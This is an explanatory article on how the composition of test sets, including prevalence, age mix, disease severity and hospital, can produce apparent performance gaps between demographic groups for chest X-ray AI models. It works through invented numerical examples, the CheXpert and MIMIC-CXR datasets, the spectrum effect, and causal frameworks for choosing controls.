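# How the make-up of a test set can create apparent performance gaps between demographic groups, and how to check for it

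## Measuring a model's performance group by group

Disaggregated evaluation measures an AI model's performance separately for each subgroup, a part of the test population that shares a characteristic such as race, sex or age, instead of reporting one figure for everybody. Researchers in medical AI use it to look for bias. If a model that reads chest X-rays misses more disease among Black patients than among White patients, they often take the difference as a sign that the model serves Black patients worse. But the difference may also come from test-set composition, which is how the people in the test data are distributed by age, sex, race, disease and other characteristics. The Black patients in the data may be younger, fewer of them may be ill, or their illness may be at an earlier stage and harder to see. Any of these can shift the error rates, even if the model handles similar patients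 the same way regardless of race.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A typical medical image model outputs a score for each image rather than a diagnosis. The score is usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a higher estimated probability of disease. Someone then has to pick a decision threshold, and the system flags every image that scores at or above it. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, above all how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. In their example, a model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who choose advanced surgery whenever the estimate reaches 10% accept up to nine such operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour.

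Each image falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model flagged it and whether it carries the label. The invented counts below cover 1,000 chest X-rays, 200 of which carry the label for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs.

| | Label present | Label absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the image | 150 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 230 |
| Model does not flag it | 50 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 770 |
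| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of images with the label that the model flags, here 150 of 200, or 0.75. Medical papers usually call it sensitivity, and machine-learning papers often call it recall. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of images without the label that the model flags, here 80 of 800, or 0.10. Specificity is one minus the FPR. The TPR and FPR are each calculated from a single column of the table. The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is calculated from a row. It is the share of flagged images that have the label, here 150 of 230, or 0.65. PPV therefore depends on prevalence, the share of the group that has the condition (20% here), as well as on the model. With more healthy patients in the data, the same FPR produces more false alarms for each true case.

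At a stricter threshold, the same model might flag only 110 of the 200 effusions and 24 of the 800 other images. TPR would fall to 0.55 and FPR to 0.03, while PPV would rise to 0.82. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows these trade-offs by plotting TPR against FPR, with one point for each possible threshold.

The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random image with the label scores higher than a random image without it. Suppose two images with effusion score 0.9 and 0.4, and three images without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each effusion image with each of the others gives six pairs. The effusion image scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model that can't tell the two kinds of image apart has an AUC of 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly has an AUC of 1.

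AUC depends only on the order of the scores. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although women at very high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold. Two groups can also have identical ROC curves, and therefore identical AUCs, while a shared threshold puts them at different points on the curve. One group then has both a higher TPR and a higher FPR. If one group's whole curve is lower, the model separates its ill patients from its healthy ones less well, and moving the threshold will not fix that. Some studies also summarise performance at one threshold with Youden's J, which is TPR minus FPR (0.65 in the table above).

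### One threshold for several groups

An overall accuracy figure can hide a complete failure on a small group. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) give the example of a test set with 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong has an accuracy of 90%. Reporting results separately for each group reveals the failure. This practice predates its use in AI, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires it for clinical trials, by race, gender and age. Researchers have compared face-recognition performance across groups since the early 2000s. The best-known example in AI, the Gender Shades study, found that three commercial gender classifiers made more errors on darker-skinned women than on women overall or on darker-skinned people overall.

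In the X-ray setting the procedure amounts to filling in the table of counts once for each subgroup. If Y is the label, Ŷ the model's decision and A the subgroup, the evaluator estimates

TPR for group a = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a)

FPR for group a = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

and compares the values across groups. The usual set-up applies one threshold to everyone. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, chose the threshold that maximised the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of PPV and TPR. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, chose the one that gave an FPR of 0.20 over all patients together.

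Separate thresholds could equalise the FPR across groups, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues list several objections. The hospital would have to know each patient's group membership. Small groups, such as those defined by race, sex and age together, have too few cases to set a threshold accurately, and the number of thresholds grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Racial categories also have unclear boundaries, and self-identification varies. Equalising both TPR and FPR is harder. Unless the groups' ROC curves cross at a suitable point, it requires deliberately making the model worse for some groups.

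When a single threshold is set using the overall FPR, the largest group in practice largely determines where it falls. The overall FPR is an average of the group FPRs, weighted by each group's share of the images without the label. A group that supplies 7% of those images could have an FPR of 0.30 while the FPR for everyone else is just above 0.19, and the overall FPR would still be 0.20.

### Four sources of a measured gap

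A gap in TPR or FPR between subgroups can come from the mix of people tested, the labels, the model, chance, or a combination of these.

Groups can differ in their mix of people, both in prevalence and in case mix, which is the blend of easy and hard cases in a group. A confounder is a characteristic that differs between the groups and also affects measured performance. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even a model that predicts as well as possible for every group will generally perform unequally across groups when their data differ. Barocas and colleagues cite a face recognition case in which the US standards agency NIST measured a higher false negative rate for images of Asian people, but noted that the time between the two photographs in each pair also differed between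 groups.

The labels may follow different criteria in different groups, or contain more errors in one group than in others. This is called annotation shift. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) describes a hospital where software extracts disease labels from radiology reports more accurately in some languages than in others. According to *No Fair Lunch* (2023), evaluators have no reliable ground truth to score the model against under annotation shift.

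The model itself may cause the gap, either because it was trained on too few images from a group or because it relies on a shortcut, which is a feature, such as a chest drain, that predicts the label in the data but isn't part of the condition. Jones and Glocker use the term "algorithmic bias" only for the errors of an imperfect model. They use "dataset bias" for differences between groups in prevalence, presentation and labelling, because even a model that fitted its data without error would reproduce them.

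Chance affects a group's measured performance more when the group is small. In one of the test sets that Glocker and colleagues used, 312 positive scans came from Black patients and 2,509 from White patients. The 95% confidence interval for the TPR was eight percentage points wide for Black patients and three for White patients.

### CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR

The dispute over how to read such gaps developed around two public collections of chest X-rays. Much research on AI for chest imaging still relies on large collections of this kind (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*). One of the two, CheXpert, contains 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 inpatients and outpatients, taken at Stanford Hospital in California between October 2002 and July 2017. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) describe how they assembled it.

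*MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset of 377,110 images from 65,379 patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The dataset covers everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, and includes every chest X-ray they had at the hospital in those years. Someone who arrived as an emergency and stayed for weeks can therefore appear many times.

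The labels come from text. Radiologists wrote a report on each examination as part of ordinary care, and software turned the reports into labels. The program that Irvin and colleagues built works in three stages:

1. It searches the report's summary for phrases that name an observation.
2. It applies grammatical rules to class each mention as positive, negative or uncertain ("cannot exclude pneumothorax" is uncertain).
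3. It merges the mentions into one label per observation.

The 14 labels cover 12 abnormalities, support devices such as pacemakers, and "no finding". The Boston collection uses the same 14. Radiologists labeled a few hundred CheXpert studies from the images, but the much larger test sets in subgroup research use the software's labels.

The software makes mistakes. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a Boston report that finds no sign of pneumonia but that the software labelled as pneumonia. They also had two radiologists review a subset of images from both collections, and the radiologists disagreed with a substantial share of the labels.

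For "no finding", a positive result is the favorable one. The software assigns this label when the report contains no positive or uncertain mention of any abnormality on its list, so the patient may still have a problem that isn't on the list. A false positive is a patient whose report mentions a listed abnormality but whom the model classifies as "no finding". Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore used the FPR for "no finding" to measure underdiagnosis. For pleural effusion, a missed patient is a false negative, so a low TPR indicates underdiagnosis.

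"No finding" is also one of the least reliable labels. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, had a radiologist label 687 reports by hand and compared the results with the software's. For "no finding", the software had a recall of 0.87 but a precision of only 0.38. Since the radiologist gave the label to 30 reports, those figures imply that the software gave it to about 68 and was right on 26. For mentions of pleural effusion, both figures were above 0.96. Precision for "no finding" is probably a good deal higher across the whole collection, because the researchers deliberately chose a sample with many abnormal reports. Only 4% of the sample was truly "no finding", while the software gives that label to about a third of the collection. Even so, some patients with disease have the label, and a model that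 calls them healthy is scored as correct. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that nobody had checked the labelling software group by group, so it was unknown whether this happens equally often in every subgroup.

The table shows the make-up of the samples that Glocker and colleagues studied. They contain 127,118 scans from CheXpert and 183,207 from MIMIC-CXR, all from patients who identified as White, Asian or Black. All percentages refer to scans.

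| | Share of scans | Mean age | Female | "No finding" | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, White | 78% | 64 | 40% | 8% | 41% |
| CheXpert, Asian | 15% | 61 | 43% | 9% | 42% |
| CheXpert, Black | 7% | 56 | 49% | 10% | 33% |
| MIMIC-CXR, White | 77% | 66 | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| MIMIC-CXR, Asian | 4% | 63 | 44% | 31% | 27% |
| MIMIC-CXR, Black | 19% | 61 | 60% | 38% | 16% |

Counting by scan gives extra weight to patients with many X-rays, and the Boston sample averages just over four scans per patient. Race is also missing for roughly 100,000 Boston X-rays. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute this to patients who never went beyond the emergency department, so comparisons by race leave those patients out.

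The two hospitals differ widely, with "no finding" on 9% of Stanford scans and 31% of Boston scans. The racial groups within each hospital also differ. Black patients were on average eight years younger than White patients in the Stanford sample and five years younger in the Boston sample. At both hospitals, Black patients' scans showed pleural effusion less often than White patients' scans and carried the "no finding" label more often. In Boston, 60% of Black patients' scans came from women, compared with 43% of White patients' scans.

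## How the mix of patients alone can produce a gap

A model can perform equally well on similar patients from two groups and still have different overall results for each group, because one group has a larger share of ill patients, young patients or hard cases. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers illustrates each effect.

### Prevalence

In the Boston sample, 27% of White patients' scans and 16% of Black patients' scans carried the label for pleural effusion. Suppose that a model has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 at both levels of prevalence. On 1,000 scans from each group it would produce these results:

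| | 27% prevalence | 16% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with effusion | 270 | 160 |
| Effusions flagged | 216 | 128 |
| Scans without effusion | 730 | 840 |
| False alarms | 146 | 168 |
| PPV | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| F1 score | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The model finds the same share of effusions in both groups and raises false alarms on the same share of the other scans. But its flags are right 60% of the time at the higher prevalence and only 43% of the time at the lower one. If p is the prevalence, then

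PPV = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

In *Clinical biostatistics XXXI. On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests* (1975), the physician Alvan Feinstein derived this formula to warn doctors about published figures for new tests. A test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a PPV of 82% when tried on 50 ill and 100 healthy people, but 47% when tried on 20 ill and 200 healthy people. Even a test no better than tossing a coin has a PPV of 91% if 100 of the 110 people tested are ill. Feinstein also considered a cancer test with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity. In a general population where 150 people in 100,000 have cancer, fewer than 1% of its positive results would be correct.

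A difference in PPV matters to doctors because a flagged patient from the lower-prevalence group is less likely to be ill. But the difference isn't evidence that the model reads the two groups' images differently.

Accuracy also depends on prevalence. It is the average of the TPR, weighted by the share of ill patients, and the specificity, weighted by the share of healthy ones. The effect doesn't appear in the table because both rates are 0.80 there. At a stricter threshold, with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.03, accuracy would be 0.86 at 27% prevalence and 0.90 at 16%, while F1 would be 0.67 and 0.64. The lower-prevalence group would therefore have higher accuracy but lower F1, with the same model and threshold. The threshold that maximises F1 also shifts with prevalence, so choosing it separately for each group can create differences in TPR and FPR that a shared threshold would not.

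Some studies report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against TPR at every threshold. When prevalence falls, PPV falls at each value of TPR, so the whole curve drops. A model that scores images at random has an expected area equal to the prevalence, so an area of 0.30 would be barely above chance at 27% prevalence but nearly twice chance at 16%.

TPR and FPR do not have this problem because each uses only one column of the table of counts. Doubling the number of healthy patients doubles both the false positives and the true negatives, so the FPR does not change, and neither does Youden's J. AUC also stays the same, because a change in prevalence alters the number of pairs of ill and healthy patients but not the share in which the ill patient scores higher.

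All this assumes that ill patients' scores have the same distribution in both groups, and that healthy patients' scores do too. Pfohl and colleagues show that this holds for any model that doesn't use group membership, provided the groups differ only in prevalence. If a model does use group membership, training tends to raise the scores of everyone in the higher-prevalence group, which increases both TPR and FPR there. The assumption also fails when the ill patients in one group are older, or less severely ill, than those in the other.

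### Age and the false positive rate

Suppose that a model's FPR for "no finding" is 0.30 among young patients and 0.15 among old patients, in Group A and Group B alike, so that it classifies those shares of the patients with an abnormality as healthy. Among the patients with an abnormality, 20% are young in Group A and 60% are young in Group B. For 1,000 such patients in each group, the results are:

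| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Young patients | 200 | 600 |
| Young patients classified as healthy | 60 | 180 |
| Old patients | 800 | 400 |
| Old patients classified as healthy | 120 | 60 |
| FPR, all ages | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The model is equally likely to miss a young patient in either group, and the same is true for old patients. But an evaluator who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the model underdiagnoses Group B.

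The calculation extends to any number of strata. A stratum is a cell of the data in which certain characteristics have fixed values, such as women aged 40 to 59. A group's FPR is the average of the FPRs in its strata, weighted by how many of its patients without the label each stratum contains:

FPR for group a = Σ P(stratum s | Y = 0, A = a) × FPR in stratum s

Only patients without the label enter this sum, so the ages of patients with the label have no effect on the FPR. Comparing the average age of everyone in Group A with that of everyone in Group B could therefore be misleading. Similarly, the TPR depends only on patients with the label.

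With two strata, the gap equals the difference between the groups' shares of young patients multiplied by the difference in FPR between young and old patients. Here that is 0.40 × 0.15, or 0.06. This gives a quick check on whether age could explain a reported gap. If the FPRs of young and old patients differ by 0.15, a gap of 0.10 would require the groups' shares of young patients to differ by 67 percentage points. Groups whose average ages differ by only a few years are unlikely to differ that much in their shares of young patients, so something else would probably be contributing.

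The gap of 0.06 still has a real effect on patients. For every 1,000 people with an abnormality in each group, the model misses 60 more in Group B than in Group A. But the problem is how the model handles young patients, and fixing that would help young patients in both groups. Retraining it on more images from Group B might do little if most of those images came from old people.

Differences in age can also hide a gap. Suppose Group A's figures stay the same and a third group, Group C, has the same age mix as Group B but lower FPRs of 0.20 for the young and 0.09 for the old. Group C's overall FPR is 0.156, only about 0.02 below Group A's, although the gap is 0.10 among the young and 0.06 among the old. If Group C's rates were 0.28 and 0.14 instead, its overall FPR would be 0.22, and it would look worse than Group A despite doing better in both age bands. Statisticians call this reversal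 Simpson's paradox.

Severity affects the TPR in the same way. If a model finds 95% of large effusions and 60% of small ones, its TPR is about 0.85 in a group where 70% of effusions are large and 0.74 in a group where 40% are. This gap can appear even if the two groups have the same prevalence and the same age distribution.

### Age and the AUC

AUC is harder to reason about because it compares ill patients with healthy ones across the whole group, so it is not an average over strata. Some of these comparisons pair an old ill patient with a young healthy one, and a model can rank many of those pairs correctly by age alone.

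A hypothetical model uses only age and gives every old patient a higher score than every young patient. Each of the two groups below has 1,000 patients, of whom half are ill and half are old.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and old | 400 | 250 |
| Ill and young | 100 | 250 |
| Healthy and old | 100 | 250 |
| Healthy and young | 400 | 250 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In Group A, 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy are old. There are 500 × 500 = 250,000 ways to pair an ill patient with a healthy one:

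- In 160,000 pairs the ill patient is old and the healthy one young, so the ill patient scores higher.
- In 10,000 pairs the ages are the other way round, so the healthy patient scores higher.
- In 80,000 pairs both patients are in the same age band and have the same score. By convention, a tie counts as half a win.

The AUC is (160,000 + 40,000) / 250,000, or 0.80. In Group B, age is unrelated to illness. The ill patient scores higher in 62,500 pairs, the healthy one in another 62,500, and the remaining 125,000 are ties, so the AUC is 0.50, no better than guessing.

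An evaluator might try to rule out effects of age and prevalence by checking that the groups have the same age mix and that equal shares are ill. The groups would pass both checks, so matching them on age and then, separately, on prevalence would leave the gap of 0.30 unchanged. The gap remains because the groups differ in how age and illness combine. To remove it, the evaluator has to match the groups on all four combinations of age and illness at once, so that both groups have the same share of old people among their ill patients and the same share among their healthy patients.

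The gap also appears at a single threshold. If the model flags everyone who is old, it has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 in Group A, while both rates are 0.50 in Group B. The model as it stands would be useless for Group B, and a hospital would need to know that. But within either age band its AUC is 0.50 in both groups, because it can't distinguish an ill person from a healthy one of the same age. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model detects signs of illness in Group A's patients and misses them in Group B's.

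### The spectrum effect in diagnostic testing

Medical researchers faced the same problem long before they began evaluating AI models. Vecchio (1966) described how investigators customarily tried out a new diagnostic test on one group of people who indisputably had the disease and another of normal people with none of the known risk factors. Most patients in ordinary practice are harder to classify.

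In a 1975 paper, Feinstein accepted that changing the relative numbers of ill and healthy people does not change sensitivity or specificity, but added that these measures depend on "the clinical composition of the tested groups, not just their sizes". He considered poorly chosen control groups the greatest problem in evaluating tests. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that studies covering too narrow a range of ill or healthy people could misrepresent how a test performs in practice. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, credit that 1978 paper with the first description of the spectrum effect, the variation in a test's performance between different kinds of patients.

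Mulherin and Miller (2002) proposed the term "spectrum effect" for what other writers had called "spectrum bias". They recommended reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for different kinds of patients, as far as the sample size allows. Usher-Smith and colleagues also prefer the newer term, because the variation is inherent in testing different people.

Many diseases are matters of degree. Diabetes, for instance, is defined as a fasting glucose level of 7.0 mmol/L or more. Laboratories measure glucose with some error, which rarely changes the result for someone whose true level is 4 or 12 but can easily change it for someone at 6.9 or 7.1. A test will therefore have lower sensitivity in a group where more of the ill people are just above the cut-off, and lower specificity in a group where more of the healthy people are just below it.

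Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this by varying the distribution of the true values. In one scenario, the true values followed a single bell curve that shifted up or down. As prevalence fell, a larger share of the ill people were near the cut-off and a larger share of the healthy people were far from it, so sensitivity fell and specificity rose. Each varied by about 30% over the range simulated. In another scenario, the true values formed two separate humps, with few people near the cut-off. At a prevalence of 20%, sensitivity and specificity were 85% and 95% with the single curve, but 98% and 99% with the two humps. Two groups with the same prevalence can therefore have quite different error rates.

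The simulations also help explain why prevalence and error rates often move together in real data, even though prevalence by itself has no effect on TPR or FPR. A population with more disease often has more severe disease, and its healthy members may be closer to being ill. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, in which about one in three had a statistically significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each additional point of prevalence. At that rate, the 11-point difference in pleural effusion prevalence between the Boston groups would raise the FPR by roughly 1 to 6 points in the higher-prevalence group. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the review compared studies of many different tests rather than demographic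 groups within one hospital.

*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) describes a study of a urine dipstick test in 366 adults at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic. Clinicians examined each patient and estimated the probability of a urinary tract infection before seeing the dipstick result. Laboratory staff who didn't know these estimates ran the dipstick test and a culture, which served as the reference. The dipstick's sensitivity was 0.92 in the 107 patients with an estimated probability above 50%, and 0.56 in the other 259. The second figure is imprecise, but the two 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. All patients had the same test, so the gap probably arose because patients with many typical symptoms had infections that were easier to detect.

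Age can have a similar influence. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied the cervical smear test in 1,781 women and found that age was among the factors that affected its sensitivity or specificity. They reserve the word "bias" for variation that also changes the likelihood ratios, and therefore the probability of disease after a given result. The positive likelihood ratio is TPR divided by FPR. If one group has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20, and another has 0.60 and 0.15, the ratio is 4 in both. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by four in either group, but the model misses 20% of ill patients in the first group and 40% in the second. An evaluator who cares about missed disease would still want to know about this difference.

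### Chest X-rays grouped by prior risk

In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) looked for a comparable effect in the Boston data. They sorted patients by pre-test probability, the chance, estimated before an X-ray is taken, that it will carry a given label. In the urine study, clinicians made these estimates. Wang and colleagues instead used a text classifier trained on discharge summaries from each patient's earlier hospital stays. Without the X-ray or any notes from the current stay, the classifier could still predict many of the labels. Its AUC was about 0.75 for edema (fluid in the lungs) and for pleural effusion, but only 0.59 for pneumonia.

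They also trained an ordinary image model and tested it on 20,770 images from patients who were not in its training data. For each of 13 labels, they compared the quarter of images with the lowest pre-test probability to the quarter with the highest. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the AUC was 0.831 in the lowest-risk quarter, 0.795 in the middle half and 0.738 in the highest-risk quarter. The drop from the lowest quarter to the highest was statistically significant for seven labels. For pneumonia the AUC hardly changed, and for fracture it was slightly, but not significantly, higher in the highest-risk quarter.

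Each cell below gives the figure for the lowest-risk quarter, then the one for the highest-risk quarter. The shared threshold gives an FPR of 0.05 across all images, and the separate thresholds give the same FPR within each risk group.

| | AUC | TPR, shared threshold | FPR, shared threshold | TPR, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.831 / 0.738 | 0.19 / 0.33 | 0.02 / 0.11 | 0.33 / 0.18 |
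| Edema | 0.900 / 0.812 | 0.25 / 0.52 | 0.01 / 0.13 | 0.60 / 0.30 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.942 / 0.876 | 0.39 / 0.69 | 0.02 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.44 |

With a shared threshold, the model finds 52% of edema cases in high-risk patients and 25% in low-risk patients. This doesn't show that it performs better on high-risk patients, because their FPR is also higher, at 0.13 against 0.01. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model generally giving high-risk patients higher scores, whether or not they have edema. When each risk group has its own threshold, the model finds 60% of cases in low-risk patients and 30% in high-risk patients, in line with the AUCs.

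Higher prevalence in the high-risk quarter cannot by itself explain these differences, because a change in prevalence alone leaves TPR, FPR and AUC unchanged. The distribution of scores must also differ between the two quarters among patients with the condition, those without it, or both.

Wang and colleagues' figures give an idea of how a difference in prior risk could affect a comparison between racial groups or the sexes, although they made no such comparison themselves. Suppose two demographic groups contain only patients from the lowest and highest quarters of prior risk for edema. In the first group, 20% of patients with edema and 20% of those without it are high-risk. In the second, both figures are 60%. If the error rates within each quarter are the same for both groups, the first has a TPR of 0.30 and an FPR of 0.03, and the second has a TPR of 0.41 and an FPR of 0.08. An evaluator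 who compared only the TPRs would conclude that the model underdiagnoses the group with fewer high-risk patients.

A simpler split gave similar results. Wang and colleagues divided patients by whether their earlier notes contained terms for a condition. For atelectasis, the AUC was 0.757 for patients with such terms in their notes and 0.831 for patients without them.

They then tested how much of the model's overall performance might come from information a doctor would already have. Image models can detect a patient's demographics and the type of scanner from an X-ray, so a model might partly infer who is likely to be ill, as the age-only model did, instead of detecting the illness. For each label, they paired every image that had it with one that lacked it but had nearly the same pre-test probability, so that prior risk could no longer help separate the two. AUC fell for all 13 labels,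 from 0.92 to 0.85 for pleural effusion and from 0.88 to 0.72 for pneumothorax (air around the lung).

A model that used only age would fall to an AUC of 0.50 if ill and healthy patients were matched by age. The X-ray model stayed above 0.50 after matching on prior risk, so it clearly does more than infer that risk. The drop in its AUC may not measure how much it relies on that inference, though, because matching may also have made the remaining comparisons harder. It kept nearly all the images with the label and discarded mostly low-risk images without it. Those that remained were harder to tell apart if, for example, they came from people with a long history of heart failure, whose chest X-rays can look abnormal even on a day without edema. When Wang and colleagues instead kept all the images and reweighted them to make the label independent of prior risk, AUC again fell for every label,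 but the fall was statistically significant for only six. They consider both explanations possible, reliance on prior risk and harder comparisons. Their data come from a single hospital and include only patients with an earlier admission, so the effect could differ in size among people arriving for the first time.

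## Deciding which characteristics to hold constant

An evaluator could match the groups on age, disease, severity, scanner, insurance or any other recorded characteristic. The same model and images can show a large gap with one set of controls and none with another, so an evaluator who tries several sets and reports only one can end up choosing the result. Choosing the controls and writing down the reasons for them before calculating any group's error rates reduces this risk.

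### The question and the make-up of the groups

The right controls depend on the question. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues define bias as a difference in performance against or in favour of a subpopulation, and by that definition nothing needs to be held constant. The unadjusted FPRs for "no finding" show how often the model misses disease among the Black and White patients who actually come to the hospital, which a hospital deciding whether to use the model needs to know. A developer might instead want to know whether the model handles similar patients alike. Answering that requires controls, and the developer has to say what "similar" means. It could mean the same age and disease, or also the same severity, hospital and type of X-ray.

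The next step is to tabulate every subgroup by age, label and how the hospital took the images. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) lists background details that help reveal mismatches in a medical dataset, including the patients' demographics and medical records, the criteria for including people, the device and protocol used for each image, and how the labels were assigned.

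Separate tables for age and for disease can hide differences that appear only when the two are combined. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, found that 7% of White, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black women over 40 in CheXpert had the label "no finding". For women under 40, the figures were 15%, 14% and 21%. The racial groups differ much more among the younger women.

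The hospital belongs in the table too. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers on data that included race for two hospitals, one in Boston (MIMIC-CXR) and one at Stanford (CheXpert). All 552 Hispanic patients in the test data came from Boston, as did 1,567 of the 2,082 Black patients, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford. A comparison by race in the combined data is therefore partly a comparison of two hospitals. Racial differences in AUC were statistically significant for 40 of the 117 models in the combined data, but for none within either hospital.

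That drop probably overstates how much the hospital mattered. In Boston alone, the median AUC difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups was 0.060, almost the same as the 0.059 in the combined data. But the difference that chance alone would produce rose from 0.035 to 0.046 because there were fewer patients.

A table can only include characteristics that were recorded. According to *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), attributes such as age and sex often fail to reflect the main factors that affect a model's performance. The paper proposes first searching the data for clusters of images on which the model does badly, then checking what the patients in each cluster have in common.

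### Drawing a causal diagram

The table shows that groups differ but not why. To show why, an evaluator can draw a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one characteristic to another means that the first influences the second.

The arrow between the image and the label is one to settle early. Castro and colleagues suggest imagining that someone edits the image digitally. If the label is a biopsy result, editing the photograph of a mole would not change it, so the arrow runs from the disease to the image. If the label is a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" after looking at the mole, an edit could change it, so the arrow runs from the image to the label. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to place, because the radiologist looked at the image but may also have known the results of blood tests. *No Fair Lunch* deals with this by adding the patient's true condition to the diagram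 as an unobserved variable that influences both the image and the label.

The evaluator then adds arrows for the ways in which the groups differ. Group membership may be associated with how common the condition is, how it looks on the image, or how people label it. The evaluator can't tell from the data alone which arrows are right. Jones and Glocker point out that one can always draw opposing diagrams that fit the same dataset equally well and lead to opposite conclusions about which measure of bias is appropriate. The evaluator therefore has to know how the disease develops, how the hospital refers patients and how the labels were made.

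### Four kinds of shift

Pfohl and colleagues use such diagrams to work out which controls can account for a gap. Their basic quantities are the inputs X (an image or a row of measurements), the label Y and the subgroup A. They describe four simple ways in which groups can differ.

| | What differs between groups | What is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs: P(X \| A) ≠ P(X) | The chance of the label for given inputs: P(Y \| X, A) = P(Y \| X) |
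| Outcome shift | The chance of the label for given inputs: P(Y \| X, A) ≠ P(Y \| X) | The mix of inputs: P(X \| A) = P(X) |
| Label shift | Prevalence: P(Y \| A) ≠ P(Y) | The inputs of people with a given label: P(X \| Y, A) = P(X \| Y) |
| Presentation shift | The inputs of people with a given label: P(X \| Y, A) ≠ P(X \| Y) | Prevalence: P(Y \| A) = P(Y) |

Covariate shift and outcome shift apply when the inputs influence the label, such as when a model predicts heart attacks from age and blood pressure. Under covariate shift, one group might be older, but a person of a given age and blood pressure has the same risk in either group. Under outcome shift, the groups might have the same ages and blood pressures, but one group smokes more and the data don't include smoking.

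Label shift and presentation shift apply when the disease affects the inputs, as in most medical imaging. Under label shift, which Bernhardt and colleagues call prevalence shift, a disease such as pleural effusion is more common in one group but looks the same in both. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives an example of presentation shift in which doctors systematically diagnose one group later, so the same disease looks more severe on that group's X-rays.

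Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once. In Pfohl and colleagues' diagrams, an unrecorded factor, rather than group membership itself, affects the inputs or the label, and that factor is more common in one group than in another.

### Why the best possible model performs unequally

Pfohl and colleagues mostly study ideal models, which output the true probability of the label given the inputs. Without better inputs, more data or computing power could not improve such a model. It will still usually perform better for some groups than for others.

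Suppose the best possible model is right 95% of the time for patients whose inputs are clear and 50% of the time for patients whose inputs are ambiguous. If 80% of Group A and 40% of Group B are clear cases, the best possible accuracy is 86% in Group A and 68% in Group B. This gap results from covariate shift, not from a flaw in the model. A developer could equalise the two figures only by making the model worse for Group A or by finding more informative inputs for Group B.

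In general, TPR, FPR, AUC and similar measures depend only on the joint distribution of scores and labels. If that distribution is the same in two groups, all these measures are equal. Pfohl and colleagues show that ideal prediction does not guarantee this in any of their settings.

### Which control accounts for which gap

They then ask whether the gap would disappear if all groups had the same distribution of a control variable. They consider three such variables: the inputs, the label and the model's score. The answer depends on the kind of shift and on whether the model receives group membership as an input.

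| Kind of shift | Model without group membership | Model with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs; also the score, if the model is ideal | Inputs or score, if the model is ideal |
| Label shift | Label | Score, if the model is ideal |
| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a mixture | None of the three | Score, if the model is ideal |

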